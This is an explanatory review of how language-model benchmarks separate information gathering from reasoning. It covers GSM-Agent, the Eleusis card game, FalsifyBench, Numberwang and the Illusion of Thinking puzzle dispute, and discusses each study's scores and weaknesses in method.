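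Even when a puzzle is new, a model may be familiar with its type, since it may have learned a method in training that works on any logic grid but on little else.

### School arithmetic with and without a search

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *GSM-Agent* by giving models the same problems with and without a search. The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to work out the total. They used a language model to separate each question from its premises and turn every premise into a document, such as a chat in which Natalia tells her father about her April sales. They put 32,315 documents from 7,323 problems into one database. In the search version, the model under test sees only the question and has a search tool that returns five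 documents at a time.

In the version without search, the model receives the question and all its documents. Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved in this form, so that a failure in the search version would not come from a broken problem. They also removed names from the text of 30% of the documents, because otherwise a model could find everything by searching for a name such as "Natalia".

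| Model | Correct answers | Found every document | Searches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 25% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% | 0.9 |

Zhu and colleagues report that searching for documents lowered GPT-5's score by about 33 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by about 80. Each loss is the difference between the model's score and 100%, a baseline that the selection of problems guarantees only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other models may make some mistakes even when given every document, in which case searching lowered their scores slightly less than reported. The scores come from a sample of 100 problems, too few to distinguish o3's performance from GPT-5's. Newer models have replaced all five, and newer scores for this benchmark don't seem to be available.

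Still, most of the loss must come from the search, since the arithmetic is easy. An ablation supports this. When Zhu and colleagues cut the database to a sixteenth of its size, keeping the same kind of problems but with fewer irrelevant documents, o3's score rose from 68% to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38% to 62%.

GPT-5 answered 67% of the problems correctly but found every document for only 52%, so it answered at least 15% of the problems correctly without finding every document. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. Others may not have required every document, because Zhu and colleagues turned unstated knowledge into explicit premises, and a model may be able to supply that knowledge itself.

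### Why did the models fail to find the documents?

Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that weaker models seldom return to a line of search after leaving it. They grouped the documents by meaning into 250 clusters and matched each search to the nearest cluster. A search in a new cluster counts as exploration, another search in the same cluster as exploitation, and a return to an earlier cluster as a *revisit*. Models with a larger share of revisits were much more accurate. Revisits made up 25% of o3's searches, 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and none of DeepSeek-V3's.

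In one example, o3 had to find out how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. Searching with the word "ledger" turned up a cluster of financial records but not the document it needed. Two searches later, it tried again with different wording and found Becky's discount. It found Kelly's discount on the 31st search, after adding the word "coupon". The documents from that search showed that the purchase was apples, and o3 found the remaining information within four more searches.

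The correlation doesn't show that revisiting causes success. A model can't revisit anything before its third search, so models that stop early will have few revisits whatever their strategy. Zhu and colleagues tested whether searching longer was enough on its own by telling three open models to continue whenever they tried to stop. One of them, Kimi K2, then averaged 25 searches instead of five. Its share of revisits rose from 12% to 32%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%.

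The same test shows why it helps to record gathering and answering separately. With the extra searches, Kimi K2 found every document for 44% of the problems, up from 24%. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, rose from 17% to 32%, yet its accuracy fell from 20% to 13%. Both models had more of the information they needed, but their answers improved little or not at all. Perhaps they missed the relevant facts among dozens of irrelevant documents.

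Zhu and colleagues also gave models a second search tool and told them to use it to revisit earlier searches. This raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 19% to 46%. But a tool with instructions to explore new searches raised it to 42%, and the two tools had nearly the same effect on DeepSeek-V3, so the benefit may come from any prompt to search more carefully. For Llama 4 Maverick, the revisit tool lowered accuracy from 20% to 11%, while the share of answers in the required format fell from 97% to 25%. Formatting therefore confounds this result, even though the environment was designed to isolate reasoning with search.

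The questions in GSM-Agent make it hard for a model to know when to stop searching. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out some context, so a model may have to answer how many clips Natalia sold "altogether" without knowing that the total covers April and May. If it finds only the April chat, it has no indication that another document exists. In ZebraArena, by contrast, a model can prove that it has enough information by checking that only one solution fits. GSM-Agent therefore also tests how well a model judges when to commit to an answer, which the card game Eleusis isolates more cleanly.

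### Fixing one half of the task

Another way to separate the two abilities is to have the tested model gather the information and a different model use it. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), each tested model explores a text environment for up to 100 steps without knowing the task. The researchers measure how many of the important places, objects and states it discovers. Qwen3-4B then carries out the task in every case, so differences in the results come from the exploration. The researchers found that poor exploration could make later performance worse.

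*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) replaces the second model with a calculation of the highest reward the agent could have earned from what it discovered. Suppose the environment offers a maximum reward of 100, the agent's discoveries would allow 70, and the agent earns 60. The agent lost 30 points through incomplete exploration and 10 through poor use of its discoveries. This method avoids the weaknesses of any particular model, but it works only where that reward can be calculated.

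Yin and colleagues studied how models choose their questions by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini investigate hidden circuits and ciphers under two conditions. In one, the models saw each reply immediately, and in the other they saw all the replies only after their last question. Accuracy was about the same in both conditions, even though a model that sees each reply immediately can use it to choose a better next question. When o4-mini investigated a circuit, for example, it switched on one input after another in order and did not change its plan in response to the results. Newer models may behave differently.

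*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports a related weakness in tasks where a model searches for the highest reward with a limited number of attempts. Simple programs that first explored and then exploited what they found did better than the models on every task. The small model Qwen2.5-7B often spent most of its remaining attempts near the first good result it found and missed a better one elsewhere.

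### Errors, conflicts and questions with no single answer

ZebraArena and GSM-Agent both depend on information always being true. In ZebraArena, a repeated question has an information gain of zero and makes a model look inefficient. If the oracle sometimes made mistakes, asking again could be the best choice, and a single false answer could rule out the true solution. Yin and colleagues include a puzzle with this kind of unreliable information, in which a model must find one heavy coin among 100 using a scale that gives one false reading in every ten. Seven truthful yes-or-no answers could identify the coin, but they estimate that the unreliable scale raises the minimum to 10 or 11.

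Models have difficulty deciding when to check a result again. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models in simulated laboratory experiments with noisy measurements. Three used most of their budget re-testing candidates. Another relied too much on single readings in one of the settings. Training models to minimise the number of questions they ask in ZebraArena might discourage the checks that unreliable tools require.

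GSM-Agent's documents never contradict one another. When two problems involved people with the same name, Zhu and colleagues gave the problems different dates so that the facts could not conflict. In the mail-order case, however, the two emails give different numbers of chairs for the same order. A model that finds both emails has finished searching but still has to decide which one to believe, and neither benchmark tests that decision.

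Both benchmarks also accept only one answer. ZebraArena excludes puzzles that have more than one solution even with all their clues. GSM-Agent lets a model reply "I don't know" but marks that reply as wrong, so a model that reports a gap in its information scores no better than one that guesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus often asked the user for the missing facts, but there was no user to reply. It scored 4%, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. If the task had been to handle an ambiguous order, asking the customer might have been the right first step.

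## How can a game separate finding a rule from knowing when to commit to it?

A model that stops searching too early in GSM-Agent may have misjudged its evidence, but it gets the same score as if it had reasoned badly. The card game Eleusis, which Robert Abbott designed in the 1950s, makes the two easier to tell apart. One player invents a secret rule about which cards are acceptable, and the others try to work it out by playing cards and seeing which ones the first player accepts. They have to find the rule and decide when they have enough evidence to announce it.

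*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) turns Eleusis into a test for language models. In the original game, several players race to find the rule, so a player's result depends partly on how good the others are. Louapre's version has only one player, and a program that never makes mistakes replaces the rule's inventor.

### A turn, a score and a guess

The model holds 12 cards from two ordinary decks. On each turn it plays one card, and the program either adds the card to a line of accepted cards or puts it aside as rejected. The model then draws a new card. If the rule is that colours must alternate and the last accepted card is the jack of spades, the program rejects the ten of clubs and accepts the ace of diamonds.

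With each card, the model also has to state the rule it thinks most likely, its confidence in that rule from 0 to 10 (7 means a 70% chance of being right), and whether it wants to make a formal guess. These answers show whether the model already had the right rule on turns when it chose not to guess.

A round lasts at most 30 turns. A correct guess on turn *t* scores 31 − *t* points, minus two points for each earlier wrong guess. Each turn of delay therefore lowers the score by one point. The round ends early if the score falls to zero. Louapre wrote 26 rules, ranging from "only red cards" to a rule that the rank may not fall after a red card or rise after a black one. Each model plays each rule three times with different shuffles, or *seeds*, which makes 78 rounds.

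Models can express the same rule in different words, so a second language model translates each guess into code. A program then plays out 100 random continuations of the game, each up to 40 turns long, and compares the guessed rule with the true one on all 52 cards at every turn. The guess counts as correct if both rules accept the same cards every time. The continuations start from the current position, which makes the check fairer. For example, if the true rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" counts as correct. The check could still reject a correct guess if the second model mistranslated it.

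### When does guessing pay?

Suppose the model's current rule has a probability *p* of being right. Compared with waiting one turn, guessing now gains one point if the rule is right and loses two if it is wrong. Guessing raises the expected score when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3. Louapre concludes that a perfectly *calibrated* model, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, should guess once its confidence passes 67%.

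This calculation looks only one turn ahead, and it assumes that a model with a wrong rule avoids the penalty by waiting. But the next card may not expose the error. Let *r* be the probability that it does. The table compares guessing now with playing one more card and then guessing unless that card contradicts the rule:

| | Points lost by guessing now | Points lost by waiting one turn |
|---|---|---|
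| The rule is right | 0 | 1 |
| The rule is wrong and the next card exposes it | 2 | 0 |
| The rule is wrong and the next card doesn't expose it | 2 | 3 |

In the last case, the model makes the wrong guess anyway and learns of its mistake a turn later. Weighting each row by its probability shows that guessing now is better when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*r*). If the next card is certain to expose a wrong rule (*r* = 1), the threshold is 2/3, as in Louapre's calculation. If the chance is one in two (*r* = 1/2), the threshold drops to 1/3. This extension is not in Louapre's article, and it is incomplete. For example, it ignores that a wrong guess can end the round when the score is low, which is a reason to be more careful. Still, the extension suggests that 2/3 is often too high.

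### The model that solved the most rounds came fifth

The first version of the results, from February 2026, covered 12 models. The current version on Hugging Face's website covers 15, counting one model twice because it ran at two levels of reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 17.3 points per round, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0 and the open model Kimi K2 with 16.2. Even a perfect player would score less than 30, because finding the rule takes some cards.

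OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro eventually solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but it ranked only fifth. On average, it waited 4.6 turns after it had the right rule before it guessed. Two other models reached nearly the same score by losing their points differently:

| Model | Average score | Lost to wrong guesses | Lost by waiting with the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | about 15 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
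| GPT 5.2 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

To measure discovery alone, Louapre rescored the same games with "no stakes". Under this scoring, a round counts as solved on the first turn when the model's stated rule is right, whether or not it guessed, and wrong rules carry no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's score rises from 17.0 to 20.5. GPT 5.2 Pro gains more than six points, the most of any model, and moves ahead of Opus. This scoring favors models that change their minds often, since a model that does so every turn gets up to 30 attempts without penalty.

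Louapre concludes that a model's caution or boldness determines its success almost as much as its ability to find the rule. The rescoring only partly supports this. Caution clearly lowered GPT 5.2 Pro's score, but the overall ranking changed little, so most of the differences between models seem to come from their ability to find the rule.

Whether GPT 5.2 Pro was too cautious also depends on the penalty for a wrong guess, which Louapre set at two points. If the penalty were five points and the models played the same way, GPT 5.2 Pro would lose another 0.4 points per round and DeepSeek V3.2 another 3.6.

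### How good are the models' confidence ratings?

Most of the models were badly overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. GPT 5.2 Pro was the best calibrated and was slightly underconfident at 80% and 90%. The others partly made up for their overconfidence by guessing less readily than the 2/3 threshold would suggest. Most of them rarely guessed below 80% confidence, and Gemini 3 Flash, at its low reasoning setting, guessed only a third of the time even at 90%.

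The 20% figure counts turns, not rounds. A round usually ends soon after the model finds the right rule, whereas a stuck model can report the same wrong rule with 80% confidence for 15 turns, and each turn counts against it. Staying that confident for so long is a fault, but the figure doesn't show how often a model is right the first time it reports 80% confidence.

In Eleusis, a model has to think of the competing rules itself, and it may be overconfident because the true rule hasn't occurred to it. Poor arithmetic is probably not the cause, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, calculate exact probabilities when the problem determines them.

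It is also unclear what a model's confidence rating measures. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a case where confidence barely tracked commitment either. When models received more evidence about questions they had no way of answering, their rate of commitment rose by 48 percentage points, while their stated probabilities moved by only about three. A test that recorded only confidence would have missed the change. Eleusis records both confidence and the decision to guess.

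### What the Eleusis scores leave open

Louapre lists several limits. No humans played the same rounds, so nobody knows whether 17 points is a good score. Three seeds per rule leave some results noisy, and 26 rules can't cover all of scientific reasoning. All the models received the same prompt, and a different one might have made them more or less willing to guess. Newer models have since replaced those at the top of the ranking.

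Luck with the cards matters too. "Only aces" is a simpler rule than "only even ranks", but models find it harder because only one card in 13 is an ace, and a model can't test a card it doesn't hold.

More recent games have tested newer models, but they separate finding a rule from being able to use it, rather than from knowing when to commit to it. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models draw paths through grids under hidden rules and scored how efficiently they solved each level compared with people. On eight of the games, telling Claude Opus 5 the rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8, so most of its difficulty lay in finding them. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it could hardly use the rules even when it had them.

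Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 text games whose rules and goals are both hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 when given them. Opus 5 won 50 without the rules, the most of any model tested on the full set. At least one person won each game on the first attempt, although the players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles. Finding rules is therefore still hard for fairly recent models. Neither benchmark has a separate, penalised decision to announce a rule, so the results don't show whether newer models have become better at knowing when to commit.

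### Do models try to refute their own rules?

Louapre did not analyse how the models chose their cards. They may have made the same mistake as many of Wason's students, who kept testing numbers that fitted the rule they already had in mind.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests how well a model finds a rule and decides when to commit to it, in a game of up to 20 turns. The model sees three items, such as two mammals and a bird, and has to find the category that the hidden rule allows. On each turn, it either guesses the rule or names three more items and the hypothesis it is testing. A second copy of the same model checks whether the new items fit the rule.

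Suppose the rule is "animals" and the model's hypothesis is "vertebrates". If the model runs a *positive test* by naming three more vertebrates, the answer will always be yes, and it will never discover that its hypothesis is too narrow. It needs a *negative test*, such as three insects. If the rule were "vertebrates" and the hypothesis "animals", the hypothesis would be too broad, and only a positive test could refute it. The psychologists Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that neither strategy is always better. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose starting items that suggest too narrow a hypothesis, so negative tests usually work best in their games.

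Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without a reasoning phase, found it in 41%. Models with a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (correlation of −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 27% of the time, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without a reasoning phase.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also had a language model compare the current hypothesis with the true rule on every turn, to see which tests refuted a wrong hypothesis. The share of tests that did so ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. This is better evidence than the final scores because it shows that negative tests did refute wrong hypotheses. It doesn't prove that they caused the higher success rates, since a stronger model may be better both at choosing tests and at thinking of the right category.

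When models answered the player's questions, most judged 85% to 95% of the sampled cases correctly. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the wrong answers had a negligible effect on success, but they checked only one test and one guess per game. If one answer in ten is wrong, a game with 15 tests has about an 80% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Many of the games they classed as free of errors probably contained some, which would make the effect of errors hard to detect.

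Bertolazzi and colleagues associate failure with proposing rules about spelling, such as that all the items start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of the games it lost. This finding has a similar weakness, because lost games go on until the turns run out, which gives a model more time to propose something strange, perhaps after better ideas have failed.

Experiments that change the prompt give better evidence about cause. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models number games like Wason's. In one version, they told the model to pick a property of its last set of numbers and build a new set with the opposite property. In another, the model had to find two complementary rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. They report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

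Their detailed results show that these averages cover only the six models that reasoned before answering. The other five improved from about 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second. The two-rule prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success from 41% to 60% when the model reasoned first, but lowered it from 33% to 10% when it didn't. A single prompt, like the one in Eleusis, may therefore favour some models over others.

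### Confounders in a very small task

*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment posted on the Alignment Forum in January 2025, used an even simpler game. Each of 11 models saw three lists of whole numbers that obeyed a hidden rule, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". The model could then propose five new lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which of them obeyed the rule. On average, the models found 11% of the ten rules. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and none of the others found more than one.

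About a quarter of the failures occurred because the model, usually a small one, did not produce the valid JSON that the experiment required. Even in a task with no tools, customer or database, formatting errors can therefore look like reasoning failures. Here they don't change the overall conclusion. The models succeeded in 12 of 110 attempts, and excluding the roughly 25 formatting failures raises the success rate only from 11% to 14%. Excluding them could matter more for a particular small model.

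Besides competing, Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged whether the proposed lists obeyed the rule and whether the final answers were right, and the researchers had developed the prompt largely by testing it on that model. They acknowledged that this may have helped it finish first.

One failed attempt shows how hard it can be, even here, to tell what caused a failure. The rule was that a list must have a prime number of items, and the example lists had five, three and seven. In its first round, o1-preview proposed five lists of three numbers each, so all of them passed regardless of which numbers they contained. It then tried a list of three decimals. The judge rejected it, although three is prime, presumably because the game was about whole numbers. o1-preview then hypothesized that any non-empty list of whole numbers would pass. The model had chosen its tests poorly by not varying the length, but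 the judge had also applied a condition that wasn't part of the rule.

The prompt had told models to avoid confirmation bias and look for tests that could prove them wrong, but they often did not. The prompts that helped in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment were more specific, which may be why they worked, but most of the models in that experiment were also newer.

### A world that no training text describes

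A model might also recognise a number rule from its training text. The researchers planned to prevent this in the larger experiment after the pilot by inventing worlds. A world might contain objects called zorples, which may or may not be "quizzleplistic" and have a numerical "zibblosity". The model could "splorficate" a zorple. A program would generate the causal laws at random, for example that splorficating a zorple doubles its zibblosity. An automated laboratory assistant would run the experiments the model requests and report the results. At the end, the researchers would test whether the model understands the world, perhaps by having it predict the results of new experiments.

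The published code *zorple-science* (eggsyntax, 2024) generates such worlds. The nonsense words also keep a model from relying on what real words suggest.

The only available account of the results is a very short one in *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of the project by one of the researchers. It reports that models can do scientific research in these toy worlds but are unreliable at it. In February 2026 it still listed the full results as forthcoming. It gives no success rates and does not describe how complicated the worlds were, so a reader can't tell whether "unreliable" means failing one time in ten or nine times in ten, or whether formatting errors played a part again.

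### What real research adds

In Eleusis, one rejected card is enough to refute a rule that predicted its acceptance. Real measurements are noisy, so a single surprising result may be an error. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its rule, the rule predicts that the next card will pass, and the card would pass only half the time if the rule were wrong. In Eleusis, a rejection should lower the model's confidence from 80% to zero. If one answer in 20 were false, a rejection should lower it only to about 29%.

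A scientist also doesn't know in advance which variables matter. The cause of a failed experiment could be something nobody thought to measure, such as the temperature of the room. An Eleusis player, by contrast, knows that the rule concerns the ranks, suits and colours of the cards and their order, and is told in the prompt that most rules fit in one simple sentence.

A model also has little reason to expect one card rule more than another, but it may have strong prior expectations about a well-known gene. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which science agents often kept their original answer after the researchers changed the data. Agents based on Claude averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% on a measure that required their answers to follow the evidence. They responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names. A card game would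 probably not reveal this problem.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26%. These agents also had to run software and handle data, so their records don't isolate the choice of tests as well as FalsifyBench does, but they suggest the weakness also appears outside games.

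The biggest difference may be that nobody confirms a guess in real research. An Eleusis player learns immediately whether its rule is right and takes a known penalty if it isn't. A researcher who publishes a wrong result may not find out for years, and can't know beforehand how much harm the mistake will do. If a wrong claim did as much harm as 20 turns of delay, the one-step calculation would put the threshold at 20/21, or about 95%, and GPT 5.2 Pro's caution might be an advantage. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that a fluent explanation or a significant result on one dataset doesn't verify a claim. They want researchers who use agents to analyse existing data to first have the agents look for ways the claim could fail.

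## Can a simple puzzle give the wrong verdict on reasoning?

Even when a program has the right answer, as in Eleusis, a score can support the wrong conclusion. The best-known dispute about this concerns a study by Apple researchers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle grows beyond a certain size, and suggested that the models may face a fundamental barrier. Critics replied that many of the failures came from impossible puzzles and overlong answers. The researchers then revised the paper, removing some of the disputed puzzles and answering the main criticisms.

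### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because scores on published mathematics tests were hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on the 2024 one, although people did better. The models' training text may have contained the 2024 questions. With a puzzle, researchers can increase the difficulty in small steps while keeping the rules the same.

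| Puzzle | Task | n | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too | Actor-agent pairs | 11 for n = 3, then roughly proportional to n |
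| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

The size n is the *complexity parameter*, the one thing that changes between easy and hard versions of a puzzle. The model had to list every move. A simulator carried out the moves in order and rejected the answer if any move broke a rule or the last one didn't reach the goal. The solution didn't have to be the shortest. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and produce.

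Shojaee and colleagues tested what written reasoning adds by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero.

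One comparison gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This helps the models that answer directly, because their short answers leave room for more attempts. But the same three regimes appeared in the ordinary accuracy figures.

At first, the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they were mostly far below their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far written reasoning can scale.

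### Were the answers too long?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply, argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and did not intend the reply as a serious rebuttal, but some of its points were valid.

The first point concerns answer length in Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last column, calculated for this report rather than taken from either paper, assumes that a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each move right.

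| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

A list for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens, but a list for 13 does not. The largest feasible puzzle was probably smaller still, because the prompt required models to include the complete list whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning, and again in the final answer. Two copies of the list for 12 disks would exceed the token limit. For larger puzzles the objection is correct, since no model could have passed however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

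However, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where listing the moves takes at most 2,550 tokens. Lawsen at first explained this by assuming that models rewrite the whole list after every move, which would use up the token budget at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen dropped the assumption.

Lawsen's revised explanation is that models choose to stop early. In one output posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Stopping early may explain some failures, and perhaps some of the drop in written reasoning. But it doesn't fit the typical failure, because the moves in a shortened list would still be correct. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. The models also failed at Checker Jumping puzzles that take 24 moves and River Crossing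 puzzles that take 11, where length is hardly a problem.

A better explanation may be that small errors add up. In the table's last column, the model's accuracy per move is the same at every size, yet its success rate falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which removes the randomness. The model failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18% of the time with the usual randomness. So random word choice didn't cause the collapse, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes that accumulate.

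Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so a constant error rate can't fully explain its failures on larger puzzles. A rate of about 2% per move, which would put the first error around move 50, would spoil nearly half of all five-disk answers. The model must therefore have become less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew, which is a real weakness but a more specific one than an inability to reason.

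### Puzzles with no solution

The clearest mistake was in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs, and a three-person boat for puzzles with more. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat, yet the study scored every model as failing these puzzles. Lawsen also says the models were penalised for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no outputs that show this.

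The revised paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that these would need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure. They don't mention that the original versions of these puzzles had no solution.

Removing them leaves much of the finding intact, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. In one published transcript, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with two pairs, although the prompt included a correct solution to that puzzle as an example of the answer format.

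Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt included an instruction to use the minimum number of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding a shortest solution is a much harder problem in general, so a model that followed the instruction may have done extra work that could not improve its score. The prompt in the revised paper omits this instruction.

### A list of moves or a program?

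The form of the answer a test requires also affects what it measures. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The solution has 32,767 moves, but the models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably.

This shows that the models knew the procedure, so a failed list of moves is no evidence that they didn't. But this is weaker evidence that they can reason, because programs for Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise and a model may remember one. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing code. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to assess their understanding. They accept that code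 would be informative for a puzzle with no known solution procedure.

Shojaee and colleagues' own attempt to separate knowing a procedure from carrying it out had mixed value. They put a procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. For Tower of Hanoi, this supports their view that execution is the problem, since the procedure determines every move. But the models probably knew that procedure already, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the less familiar Checker Jumping.

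There, however, the supplied procedure was a trial-and-error search, which tries each possible move and goes back when it reaches a dead end. Writing out this search can take many more steps than the solution has moves. A model that fails to complete it may still be able to follow a short procedure.

### What a replication confirmed and overturned

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*). To avoid long answers in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the only cause.

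The experiment doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because every request in a run has to succeed. It may also have made the task harder in one respect, because a model in the middle of a solution has to work out from the position of the disks how far it has got, whereas a model that writes the whole list can continue the pattern.

In another test, two copies of the model took turns on the puzzle. The pair began to struggle at only four disks. Its moves were mostly legal, but it often went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Unlike the single model, the pair kept using many tokens on puzzles it couldn't solve.

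Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. A boat that holds four people can get any number of pairs across, but a boat for three can get at most five pairs across, and a boat for two at most three. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

This overturns the impression that reasoning models can't handle River Crossing, but correcting the impossible puzzles explains only part of the change. The puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat was solvable in both studies. Most of the models in the Apple study failed it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it easily, probably because Gemini was better at this task.

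The success with 100 pairs is also less impressive than it sounds, because the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. If the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Each pair stays together, so no rule is broken. Repeating these two trips takes everyone across in 197 crossings without any planning. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, no such shortcut exists, and a model has to search for one of the few sequences that work.

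The same problem affects comparisons between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues find this surprising because there are far fewer possible sequences of 11 crossings than of 255 disk moves. But a player who knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi doesn't have to search, as Lawsen's comparison of the puzzles also implies. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. If so, their puzzles don't fully avoid the influence of training text, although avoiding it was one of the reasons for using them.

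### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the method to nine puzzles and six models. The new puzzles include Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and *satisfiability*, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a set of logical conditions holds. Each puzzle has five or more levels of difficulty.

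OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but average success across the six models fell sharply between the third and fourth levels. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the levels at which they failed don't show what the newest models can do.

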